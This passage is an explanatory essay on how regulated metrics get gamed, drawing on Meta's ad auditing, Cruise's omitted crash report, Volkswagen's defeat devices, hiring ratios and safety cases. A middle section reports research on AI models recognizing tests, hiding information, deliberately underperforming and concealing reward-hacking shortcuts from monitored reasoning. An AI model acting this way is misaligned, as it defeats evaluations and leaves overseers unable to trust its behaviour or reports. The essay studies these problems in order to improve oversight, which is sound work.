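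Privacy is a harder problem. The researchers knew each voter's race from public records, but a landlord won't, and the settlement bars Meta from offering targeting options that describe protected groups. So Meta would have to split the budget itself and assign each user to an estimated racial group before showing the ad. Its current design uses estimates of race only in aggregate and keeps them out of individual auctions. The researchers acknowledge some of these difficulties and don't offer budget-splitting as a final solution.

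Their paper includes no response from Meta. Meta's engineers published their own paper two years earlier, without figures for reach or cost. They argue that tying the baseline to each advertiser's targeting should keep the ads reasonably relevant to the people who see them.

### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays for its work, with the Justice Department's consent. For each housing ad, Guidehouse receives total impressions by group, without records of individual users. It recalculated all the coverage figures for mid-2024, and its results matched Meta's exactly. That confirms Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse used counts supplied by Meta and ran no ads of its own to test them. It also receives no information on costs, so it couldn't have noticed what Imana and colleagues found.

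Guidehouse examined how the measurement could go wrong, partly by using synthetic data it had created, and found that the results were sensitive to how Meta estimates race. Meta doesn't ask users for their race, so it uses a standard method that combines a person's surname with the makeup of their neighbourhood, and assigns the user to a group if the estimated probability is at least 50 percent. Guidehouse accepted that threshold as normal practice. It also found that Meta had left some impressions out of the calculation, for instance where it couldn't estimate a user's location, but that the omissions were too small to affect compliance.

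Errors in the estimates can hide real disparities. Suppose 60 percent of an ad's impressions go to Black users and 40 percent to White users, when the eligible shares are 42 and 58 percent. The true variance is 18 percent. If the method misclassifies a quarter of each group as the other, Black users appear to receive 55 percent of the impressions and make up 46 percent of the eligible audience, so the measured variance is 9 percent and the ad passes. The error rate here is hypothetical, but any error of this kind shrinks the measured gap.

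The same estimates determine the controller's reward. Because they rely partly on neighbourhood, a Black user in a mostly White area is more likely to count as White. The controller could be rewarded for showing an ad to Black users in mostly Black areas while neglecting those elsewhere. We don't know whether it does this. The results from the paired ads are somewhat reassuring, because the researchers took race from voter records instead of Meta's estimates and still found that the disparities shrank.

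### After June 2026

The settlement's extended term and the court's oversight were due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. There seems to be no public account of a further extension, or of whether Meta has kept the system running since then. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest from October 2024 and revised that December. The settlement called for a compliance report every four months, so there may be later ones that the department didn't post there.

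Meta still has to obey the Fair Housing Act, but the settlement's coverage targets bound it only during the agreement's term. If the system is still running and nothing has replaced those targets, it now handles housing ads without binding targets, as it did employment and credit ads when Imana and colleagues tested them.

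## Checking the reported number

A company can report every braking event accurately and still mislead its regulator if its cars brake differently when someone is measuring them. So a regulator has to check both that the figures are true and that the system behaves the same way when no one is measuring it. Better auditing helps with false figures but does little about a system that behaves well only during the audit.

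### What Cruise left out

A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 after failing to detect that she was underneath. Cruise reported the crash on time but left out the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes the omission in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The next morning, Cruise employees summarized the crash for NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. The written report that afternoon also omitted the dragging, although NHTSA required details of what happened after the crash. Cruise handed over the full video the same day but didn't correct the omission then or in its next report, ten days after the crash.

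Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms of a three-year agreement. NHTSA imposed a separate penalty of $1.5 million, and the California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, according to SFist (2024). The three penalties total about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million to $12 million the injured woman reportedly received in a settlement.

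Losing its Californian permit to operate without a driver hurt Cruise far more. The California State Assembly says that the DMV withdrew the permit after claims that Cruise had paused the video before the dragging. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. Cruise never regained the permit, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

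The omission hid a defect but wouldn't have changed Cruise's crash rate, because Cruise did report the crash. An auditor who only recalculated the rate, as an outside reviewer did with Meta's coverage figures, would have found nothing wrong. NHTSA found the omission by watching the video it had requested. Cruise also amended four other crash reports to add detail. NHTSA's settlement then required Cruise to report its mileage and fleet size, which the general crash-reporting order doesn't require.

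To find missing events, auditors have to sample the raw driving logs. Suppose a company left ten braking events out of a year's reports. An auditor who reviews a random 5 percent of the driving has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Reviewing 20 percent raises the chance to 89 percent. If only one event is missing, the chances are 5 and 20 percent, so sampling is much better at detecting repeated omissions than a single serious one.

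Regulators also need evidence that the company doesn't control. According to the California State Assembly, the state's DMV knew about driverless cars stranded in traffic only from social media and news reports. Police in California can now issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, but the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV. The DMV would have to check police records to know whether it has received every notice.

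### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

Companies choose and pay their own auditors in many industries, including finance. Some of the best evidence on how this affects audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution board.

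Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
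- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors presumably didn't take all the readings they reported. The researchers ran their own checks at these plants and found that 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than a very clean result. The gap between the audits and the researchers' checks was especially large for particulates. *Unique study reduces pollution in India*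 (2013) reports that 59 percent of plants broke the legal limit, but standard audits cited only 7 percent.

The new arrangement made a false report of compliance about 80 percent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from using more honest firms. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The board approved similar reforms in 2012 and put them into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study.

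The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants choose their auditors, an auditor gains business from a reputation for leniency even when someone rechecks the readings. A plant can also pay an assigned auditor on the side if nobody rechecks the readings. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part might therefore get much less than an 80 percent improvement.

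Rechecking is also harder for self-driving cars than for factories. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later, but nobody can repeat a particular hard stop on the road. The auditor has to rely on the car's logs and video, so the regulator needs a rule that stops companies from deleting or editing them before the audit.

### Behaving better during measurement

Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming. Duflo and colleagues note that a plant could run its pollution controls or reduce its boiler load on the day of the audit. An honest auditor would then record a low reading, and a surprise visit two weeks later would find a higher one. This probably doesn't explain most of the false compliance, because auditors under the new system also announced their visits and their readings were much more accurate. But making auditors independent couldn't by itself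 have prevented plants from lowering their emissions just for the audit.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run their full emissions controls only during regulators' tests. These tests took place in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. The software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratory readings were accurate, so checking the arithmetic or the instruments would not have exposed the problem.

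Researchers at West Virginia University found excess emissions from Volkswagen cars by driving them on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. They published their measurements in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted cheating on laboratory tests in September 2015. The European Union began requiring on-road emissions tests for new models in 2017. Road tests are harder for a car's software to detect, but traffic, hills and weather make the results noisier than in a laboratory, so the EU initially let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road.

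People can also respond to a measurement schedule without special software. Under the US Clean Air Act, many air-quality monitors ran only one day in six, on dates the government published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare air quality near these monitors on days they ran and days they didn't. Particle pollution was about 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. The gap was larger when an area was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard, and cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days.

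A gap of 1.6 percent is small, and asking residents to drive less on a bad day is legal. But the largest gaps were in the areas that regulators most needed to measure accurately. The satellite was a useful check because it also collected data on days when the monitors were off. A regulator could similarly check self-driving cars by comparing a company's announced test drives with its ordinary trips on the same streets.

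### How training could teach a system to recognize a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to detect the test, but training could produce similar behaviour without anyone intending it. Suppose a company trains driving software in simulation, and one scene in 20 reproduces a regulator's pedestrian test. In any scene, the software loses 1 point of progress by driving cautiously around a pedestrian. In the test scenes, driving cautiously also passes the test, which earns 5 points, but in ordinary scenes caution earns nothing.

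| Behaviour | Average reward per scene |
|---|---|
| Never cautious | 0 |
| Always cautious | −0.75 |
| Cautious only in test scenes | +0.20 |

If the test always uses the same dummy on the same empty track, the software can distinguish test scenes from others, and training will favour caution only in the test scenes. This can happen without the software having any concept of a regulator or a test, because it only has to learn that a certain kind of background goes with a reward for slowing down, much as it learns that a red light goes with a penalty for driving on.

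Larger rewards for passing don't solve this. If passing earned 30 points, always being cautious would average +0.50, but being cautious only in test scenes would average +1.45. The company could reward caution in every scene, or the regulator could make its test scenes indistinguishable from ordinary driving. A narrower rule can block a particular trick. For example, the 30-second window for crash reports covers software that gives up control just before impact. But such a rule can't cover cues nobody has noticed.

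There seems to be no documented case of driving software that learned to recognize an official test. Simple overfitting is more likely, as with the planner that swerved for roadworks in the opposite lane. That planner had learned a response that was too narrow, whereas the software in this example has learned two and uses the better one only in tests. Test recognition is harder to find than overfitting because more tests of the same kind will make the system look better.

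In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025), language models judged whether 1,000 transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that can spot a test when asked may not act differently during one.

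*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop hiding relevant information from its users or developers. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the trained model wrote more often that it was probably in a test, and it hid information more often when the researchers altered its reasoning to remove that belief. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

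After further training to improve its abilities, a version of the model often tried to work out what a test was for and how its answers would be graded. In a test of whether models deliberately underperform, it often seemed to conclude that it was supposed to do badly, and did so. In 2026, Anthropic's Fable model reportedly justified some misbehaviour on the grounds that the situation was only a simulation. Recognizing a test can thus make a model look better or worse than it is, and the size of the error is hard to estimate.

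The systems in these results were trained on a lot of text about AI testing, whereas driving software wasn't. The results also don't show that reinforcement learning caused the systems to recognize tests. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers could perhaps use it to check whether a particular test is training a system to recognize tests.

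### Secret tests and published tests

Keeping a test's contents secret stops companies from training on it, but it also stops them from preparing for it and outsiders from judging its quality. The economist Edward Lazear analysed the choice between secrecy and disclosure in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). In his main example, police can watch only a fraction *p* of the roads, and a driver gains V by speeding but pays a fine K if caught.

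If the police keep their locations secret, drivers obey the limit everywhere when the expected fine (the fine times the share of roads watched) is greater than the gain from speeding, and nowhere when it is less. If the police announce their locations, drivers obey only on the watched roads, as long as the fine is greater than the gain. Suppose police watch 5 percent of roads. When the fine is 30 times the gain, the expected fine is 1.5 times the gain, so drivers obey everywhere if the locations are secret. When the fine is only five times the gain, the expected fine is a quarter of the gain, so drivers speed everywhere if the locations are secret but obey on the watched 5 percent if they are announced.

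Lazear applied the same reasoning to schools. Announcing the content of an exam makes sense for pupils who find learning hard, because they may otherwise give up. For pupils who learn easily, a broad and unpredictable exam encourages them to learn the whole subject.

The argument for announcing checks depends on the tested part being valuable in itself. Preventing speeding on a road protects the people on it, and a pupil who learns only the announced topics still knows something useful, but a car that brakes well only on a test track protects nobody. Announcing checks therefore makes more sense when they take place in situations that matter, such as near school buses, than on a closed course.

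There are reasons to publish a test besides weak penalties. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, which they couldn't do if the test were secret. Publication also lets outsiders object to a bad test. San Francisco could challenge California's 35 mph condition for braking reports only because the DMV had published the draft. If a test is secret, companies that fail it and people harmed by a car that passed may reasonably wonder whether the agency applied it fairly.

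The US Federal Reserve has had this dispute over its *stress tests*, which estimate how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. For years the Fed published general descriptions of its models but withheld many details. It argued that full disclosure could let banks adjust their holdings to look safer without becoming safer, and could lead them all to buy the assets on which the models projected small losses. Banking groups sued in December 2024, complaining that the Fed was using models outsiders could not examine to set binding requirements.

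In October 2025, the Fed proposed publishing its stress-test models and taking public comments on the models and scenarios. In February 2026, it decided to leave banks' stress-test capital requirements unchanged until 2027 so that it could consider the comments on the models. Disclosure should improve the models if outsiders find errors. But a bank with the full model can calculate how any change to its holdings would affect its result, just as a developer with a benchmark's scoring code can test any change to its software.

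A regulator can reduce the conflict by publishing the rules and the range of conditions but keeping the specific test cases secret. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has moved in this direction. Its 2026 protocols publish the test scenarios but vary the conditions, so a braking system tuned to one standard set-up should do worse than one that works across a range of conditions.

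When test cases are drawn at random, the result depends partly on luck. Suppose a car must pass 90 of 100 randomly drawn scenes, and its software would pass 92 percent of all possible scenes. It would fail the test about 18 percent of the time. With 1,000 scenes and the same 90 percent pass mark, it would fail only about 1 percent of the time. Running 1,000 scenes is easy in simulation but expensive on a track, where an agency may need to allow a second attempt.

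A company also learns about the test each time it repeats it. Manheim warns that secrecy tends to wear off as people see which behaviour earns rewards, and that officials may leak a metric if they are themselves judged by the results. Even without a leak, a company that can submit many versions can keep whichever happens to score highest. If 50 versions each had a 90 percent chance of passing any given scene, and failed independently of each other, the best of them would pass about 96 scenes in a test of 100. Because secrecy wears off, Manheim considers secret metrics more useful when the regulator uses them once and then replaces them, as schools do with exam papers. An agency could publish each set of scenes after use, which would let outsiders check the old test without helping companies with the next one.

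Manheim also discusses choosing part of a metric after companies have acted. For example, an agency might announce five braking measures, then ignore any that companies appear to have gamed. This would discourage gaming, but it would also let officials favour a company by discarding the measures on which it did badly. The agency could reduce this risk by leaving the choice to someone with no stake in the result, or by drawing the measures' weights at random using a procedure fixed in advance. Companies would still be unsure what to improve in either case.

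In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) model a combination of public tests, private tests and audits in federated learning, where several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. They find that weak penalties leave gaming worthwhile, while excessive ones also discourage harmless cooperation. The results support combining the methods, but a transport agency can't use the simulations to decide how many of its tests to keep secret.

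### When training weakens a check

Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the company trains on the evidence that the checker relies on. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model did a task properly or took a shortcut that merely earns the reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning.

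Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and only 80 of the 126. Counting the mentioned shortcuts would have shown a 10 percent improvement, and counting the vocabulary would have shown an even larger one, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

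This was a small training run, separate from any production model, and the signs in the solutions are an imperfect measure too. But in a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

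A company could also make its driving software's reports less reliable by training on them. If training penalized the entry "no recognized object" in California's braking reports, the software might learn to brake less often when nothing was there, or it might learn to name an object whenever it braked, even when it hadn't recognized one. The DMV would see fewer unexplained stops in both cases and would need the camera footage to tell which had happened.

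## Reward, constraint, held-out test or no metric

A company can treat a mandated metric as a reward to raise, a limit to stay within, or a test to keep out of training. An agency can also require a written safety argument instead of a single metric. California's braking rule requires a monthly count but doesn't mention training, so each company decides how to use the count in developing its software.

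### Training on the metric

If the law requires fewer injuries, companies should presumably train their cars to avoid injuries, and it would be odd for a regulator to forbid that. Meta trained on a version of its fairness metric, and racial gaps in its housing ads shrank. A ban on training with the regulated metric would also be hard to enforce. A company that couldn't penalize braking above 5 m/s² could penalize braking above 4.5 m/s² and get nearly the same software.

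Pressure on a metric can also produce improvements with almost no loss of accuracy. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, cite research showing that developers can often find several models with about the same accuracy but very different gaps between groups. A developer who never looks at the gap has no reason to pick the fairer model.

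When a metric is the training objective, a model can score well by exploiting gaps in the metric's definition. Raghavan and Kim note that a model whose predictions are random passes any test that compares selection rates. A hiring system trained only to equalize those rates could therefore earn a perfect score by choosing applicants at random. Developers avoid this by also rewarding accuracy, but they then have to set the trade-off in advance, and they have little control over anything they forgot to include. For example, the model may rely heavily on where applicants went to college if nobody specified that it shouldn't. An expert comparing a few hiring tests by hand would be more likely to notice this.

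The danger grows with the system's freedom to act, and driving software has far more options than Meta's controller had.

### Optimizing within a limit

For a hiring model, treating the metric as a constraint gives the problem

maximize A(x) subject to r(x) ≥ 0.8

where x is the model's parameters, A is its accuracy and r is one group's selection rate divided by another's. Suppose the best accuracy a developer can reach at each ratio, in percent, is

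A = 80 − 200(r − 0.7)²

Without the limit, the developer chooses a ratio of 0.7 and gets 80 percent accuracy. The limit requires a ratio of at least 0.8, and accuracy falls from 78 percent at 0.8 to 62 percent at 1, so the developer chooses exactly 0.8. At any higher ratio, the developer could lower the ratio slightly, gain accuracy and still comply. The limit has no effect only if the model the developer would choose without it already complies.

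A reward could produce the same result, since a developer who maximized A + 40r with no limit would also end up at 0.8. But the two behave differently when conditions change. If raising the ratio reduced accuracy twice as much, the ratio would fall to 0.75 under the reward but stay at 0.8 under the limit. If accuracy instead peaked at a ratio of 0.85, the reward would raise the ratio to 0.95, while the limit would have no effect. The best argument for a constraint is that it doesn't let a company trade compliance for accuracy, and gives it no further reason to look for loopholes once it complies.

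However, a model exactly at the limit has no margin for chance and will fall short in about half of all applicant pools. Suppose an employer selects 40 percent of the favoured group and has 200 applicants in each group. To be 95 percent sure of measuring a ratio of at least 0.8, it needs a true ratio of about 0.98. With 2,000 applicants in each group, 0.86 is enough. If the agency ignores sampling error, a small employer therefore needs a much higher true ratio than a large one to meet the same limit.

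### The four-fifths rule in hiring

The limit of 0.8 comes from the *four-fifths rule* in guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978. Under this rule, a hiring test is suspect if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. Raghavan and Kim stress that this was a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate, and that courts don't treat it as decisive. But employers below the ratio might have to prove that their tests were valid, which was expensive, so employers had a strong incentive to stay above it.

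If an employer selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails. If it cuts the men's rate to 37 percent, the ratio is 0.81 and it passes. With 100 applicants of each sex, three men lose their places and no woman gains one. Selecting two more women would also have been enough, but everyone selected has to be interviewed, so cutting the men's rate means fewer interviews. An employer with exactly 70 places to fill can't simply select fewer men and would have to give two of their places to women.

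Employers can also choose the cutoff score. Suppose two groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages are 0.3 standard deviations apart.

| Higher-scoring group selected | Lower-scoring group selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 70% | 59% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 84% | 0.93 |

An employer could let 70 percent of the higher-scoring group through an automated screen, report a ratio of 0.84, and then interview only the top scorers. If 10 percent of the higher-scoring group got interviews, the ratio among interviewees would be 0.57. Raghavan and Kim warn that passing at an early stage can hide a later disparity like this. They also show that selective employers can fail the ratio test over a small gap. Hiring 2 percent of White applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants fails, but hiring 90 percent and 73 percent passes,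 even though the second gap affects far more people.

The rule may not last much longer at the federal level. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, then moved to rescind them, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it sent its proposal to the White House for review. National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to act in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, and that other agencies could go on using the guidelines. Models built to meet the ratio could also remain in use after the rule ends.

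### A hiring system built to meet the ratio

Pymetrics, a start-up, built hiring models that had to pass the four-fifths test before release. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, the company trained a model to distinguish the employer's best current staff, usually 50 to 100 people, from a sample of other players. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company then tested possible models on a "bias group" of more than 10,000 past players who had given their sex and race. It released the most predictive model that passed, or no model if none did.

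Wilson and colleagues audited this process in 2020. They tried to get a biased model through by manipulating the staff data an employer would supply, and failed. They also confirmed that the models didn't use sex or race as inputs. Pymetrics paid their university for the audit and several of its employees co-wrote the paper, but the auditors published their contract and kept control of the findings. The audit was narrow in scope. The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the ratio or to examine combinations of race and sex, and they didn't assess whether the games predicted job performance.

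Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) later obtained records of about 4.2 million real applications that pymetrics scored between 2018 and 2022 for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Overall, pymetrics' models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But of the 772 individual positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6 percent had a ratio below 0.8 and a gap that chance was unlikely to explain. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

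These results don't show that pymetrics gamed the ratio. Its models had to pass on the bias group, and applicants for a particular job can differ from past players in ways that affect their scores. Raghavan and Kim make the general point that a model may pass in New York City and fail in Atlanta. The company said it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but Wilson and colleagues didn't audit that step. About 60 percent of applicants in the later study hadn't stated their race, which makes its results less certain.

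How an agency pools the data can matter as much as the limit. If a vendor only had to meet the 0.8 limit across all its clients combined, high ratios in some jobs could offset low ones in others. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to test each position separately, although smaller samples will make each result noisier.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the ratio in a yearly audit of selection rates by sex and race, but it sets no minimum. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) finds the choice of ratio understandable, because employers can calculate it without knowing which applicants would have done the job well, but calls it misleading as the only measure of fairness.

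Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, since employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. As a result, outsiders can't tell an employer that is ignoring the law from one that has decided it doesn't apply, a problem Wright and colleagues (2024) named in *Null Compliance*. An employer with an embarrassing ratio has an obvious reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

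The published audits are hard to interpret too. Just over half included at least one ratio below 0.8. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belonged to the group in question and none had been selected. This assumption is deliberately extreme, but the figure was still 28 percent when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

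Some audits hardly measured the tool. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants. It also allows test data when real data are scarce, and some auditors generated applicants' scores at random. With enough simulated applicants, random scores give every group nearly the same selection rate.

The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 called enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Nothing in these findings suggests that employers trained their tools to improve the published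 ratio. They had little reason to, since the law set no minimum and there was little risk of a penalty. Even without such training, the ratio was a poor guide because the rules on data were loose.

### Keeping the metric out of training

A *held-out metric* is used to evaluate a system but not to train it or choose between versions, so it is more likely to stay informative. It works best when it draws on different information from that used in training. Suppose a model learns to predict performance reviews, and past managers reviewed women unfairly. If accuracy is measured against those reviews, the model will score well for copying the managers. A comparison of selection rates doesn't use the reviews, so it can still reveal the gap between men and women. Raghavan and Kim count this among the main strengths of such comparisons, and think the comparisons work better as a check on past decisions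 than as a target for new models.

Developers can lose this benefit without training on the metric. Suppose every version of a hiring model would, in the long run, select 40 percent of one group and 30 percent of another. The ratio is 0.75, so every version should fail a threshold of 0.8. The company tests each version on a fresh random sample and keeps any that reaches 0.8. The table shows the chance that at least one version passes.

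| People tested per group | 1 version | 10 versions | 50 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 23% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 7% | 51% | 97% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 9% | 38% |

The version that passes is no fairer than the others, and its ratio should fall back towards 0.75 with real applicants. The test becomes unreliable more slowly if the company tests similar versions on the same people, because the versions' errors then tend to coincide. Larger samples also help, but a company that builds hundreds of versions can still get one past the test by chance, even with a fairly large sample.

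Pymetrics kept its bias group out of training but used it to choose between models, so the group acted as a constraint, not a held-out test. The group had more than 10,000 people split evenly among five racial categories, or roughly 2,000 in each, as in the middle row of the table. The company's models shared many features and were tested on the same bias group, so the leak was probably smaller than the table shows. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the later failure came from this kind of selection and how much from differences between the bias group and real applicants. Their study of real applications was closer to a held-out test.

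A regulator would struggle to enforce the separation by inspecting companies. Wilson and colleagues could trace how pymetrics used its data, but they had the company's cooperation and looked at only a handful of its projects. They also had to assume that the code they saw matched the code in use. A regulator would need similar access to every training run, and would still have to decide whether a penalty on braking above 4.5 m/s² counts as training on the 5 m/s² metric.

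It's also not clear that an agency should want a strict separation. A self-driving company records its own hard stops and should investigate them. A rule that stopped its engineers from using what they learned would protect the metric but leave the public less safe.

The separation is more realistic if the agency holds the test itself. It can then keep the cases secret, limit the number of attempts and use new data each time. This could work for driving scenes, because many cars can face the same scene. Raghavan and Kim explain that it's much harder in hiring, because one vendor's model needs video interviews and another's needs questionnaire answers, so a regulator would have to collect a new dataset for almost every model. A less demanding rule would make the company name its chosen version first and then report the results from the next group of real applicants, good or bad. But those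 applicants would be exposed to a model that may be unfair.

### Safety cases and general duties

An agency that distrusts every available metric can ask for a safety case. California's 2026 rules require companies seeking driverless permits to describe their safety cases. The DMV wants an account of how a company's evidence supports its claims, but not all of the evidence, which it thought could be too technical and bulky. It doesn't prescribe a standard because it recognizes several ways to show that an automated car is safe.

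Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard for automated vehicles that centres on the safety case. In his book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), he argues that being safer than the average human driver isn't enough. Companies can't prove before launch that their cars are safer. A fleet could also reduce total deaths while killing more pedestrians, and a good average wouldn't excuse a particular instance of negligent driving. A safety case can address these problems separately.

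Koopman would keep metrics. Under UL 4600, companies use them to check whether the claims in a safety case still hold. If the case depends on the car detecting pedestrians at 50 metres in rain, the company should track how often it misses them. A bad result means the safety case needs repair. This gives engineers a reason to look for bad results, though managers still have reasons to hide them.

Some rules specify a result and let companies decide how to achieve it. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that such rules depend on the regulator's ability to define and measure the result it wants. For example, the crash test that US airbag rules required in the early 1990s used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, and airbags powerful enough to protect a man that size killed some children and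 small adults.

In earlier work, Coglianese and David Lazer examined rules that make companies analyse their own risks and plan how to control them. They thought this approach suited industries where companies differ widely and regulators find results hard to measure. That describes the self-driving car industry fairly well, and a safety case is a plan of this kind.

But a company can also shape a written argument to please its reader. The SFMTA objected that California relied too much on general descriptions and too little on documented performance. Applicants must describe how their cars interact with emergency workers, and the SFMTA was "confident" that all of them would say they did so safely and legally. San Francisco police reported that cars had driven around officers who were trying to close a road. During motorcades, officers had to park a motorcycle in front of each driverless car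 to keep it still. The SFMTA wanted figures, such as how many emergency calls a company's remote staff answered within 30 seconds.

A safety case can fail badly without anyone optimizing a number, if its writers argue for the conclusion they expect. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case should have identified the danger but had become a paperwork exercise, because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was already safe.

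Safety cases are also hard to compare, for example when one company relies on simulation and another on road tests, so a company refused a permit may suspect favouritism. Companies that apply repeatedly will learn which arguments the reviewers accept. California reduces these risks by also collecting monthly counts and demanding information about particular incidents.

An agency could impose only a general duty, such as not exposing the public to unreasonable risk. A company can't train its software to stay just within a limit that nobody has written down, and the duty covers dangers the agency never thought of. But companies don't know in advance what will satisfy the duty, and may learn only when a court rules on a crash, by which time the software has probably changed many times.

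### What the choice turns on

The choice depends most on whether anyone can check that the goal is being met using evidence that isn't part of the company's training. Researchers could test Meta's reward by buying ads and using voter records in place of Meta's estimates of race. If such a check is quick, letting companies train on the metric is a reasonable risk, because outsiders can find a gap in the metric's definition before it does much harm. Without a quick check, a rising score is weak evidence of progress, and an agency shouldn't grant permits based on it.

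The choice between a reward and a limit also depends on whether some level of the metric is good enough. Fewer deaths are always better, so a reward might bring improvements that a limit would not. Raising a hiring ratio from 0.95 to 1 may achieve little, and rewarding that increase adds to the incentive to exploit the metric's definition, so a limit makes more sense there.

The value of a safety case depends on who reviews it, because an agency with experienced engineers can notice a hazard that the company left out. An agency without such engineers may learn more from a crude crash count, which it can at least compare with police and hospital records.

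An agency can combine these approaches. For example, it might let companies train on a hard-braking metric, set a limit on injury crashes, and withhold a set of driving scenes for a final test.

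## Testing a draft metric before adopting it

Companies may train on a metric once it becomes law, so a regulator can learn a lot by training a system on the draft first. No agency seems to have carried out all six steps of the procedure below on a metric for learned systems, but researchers have tried most of them separately.

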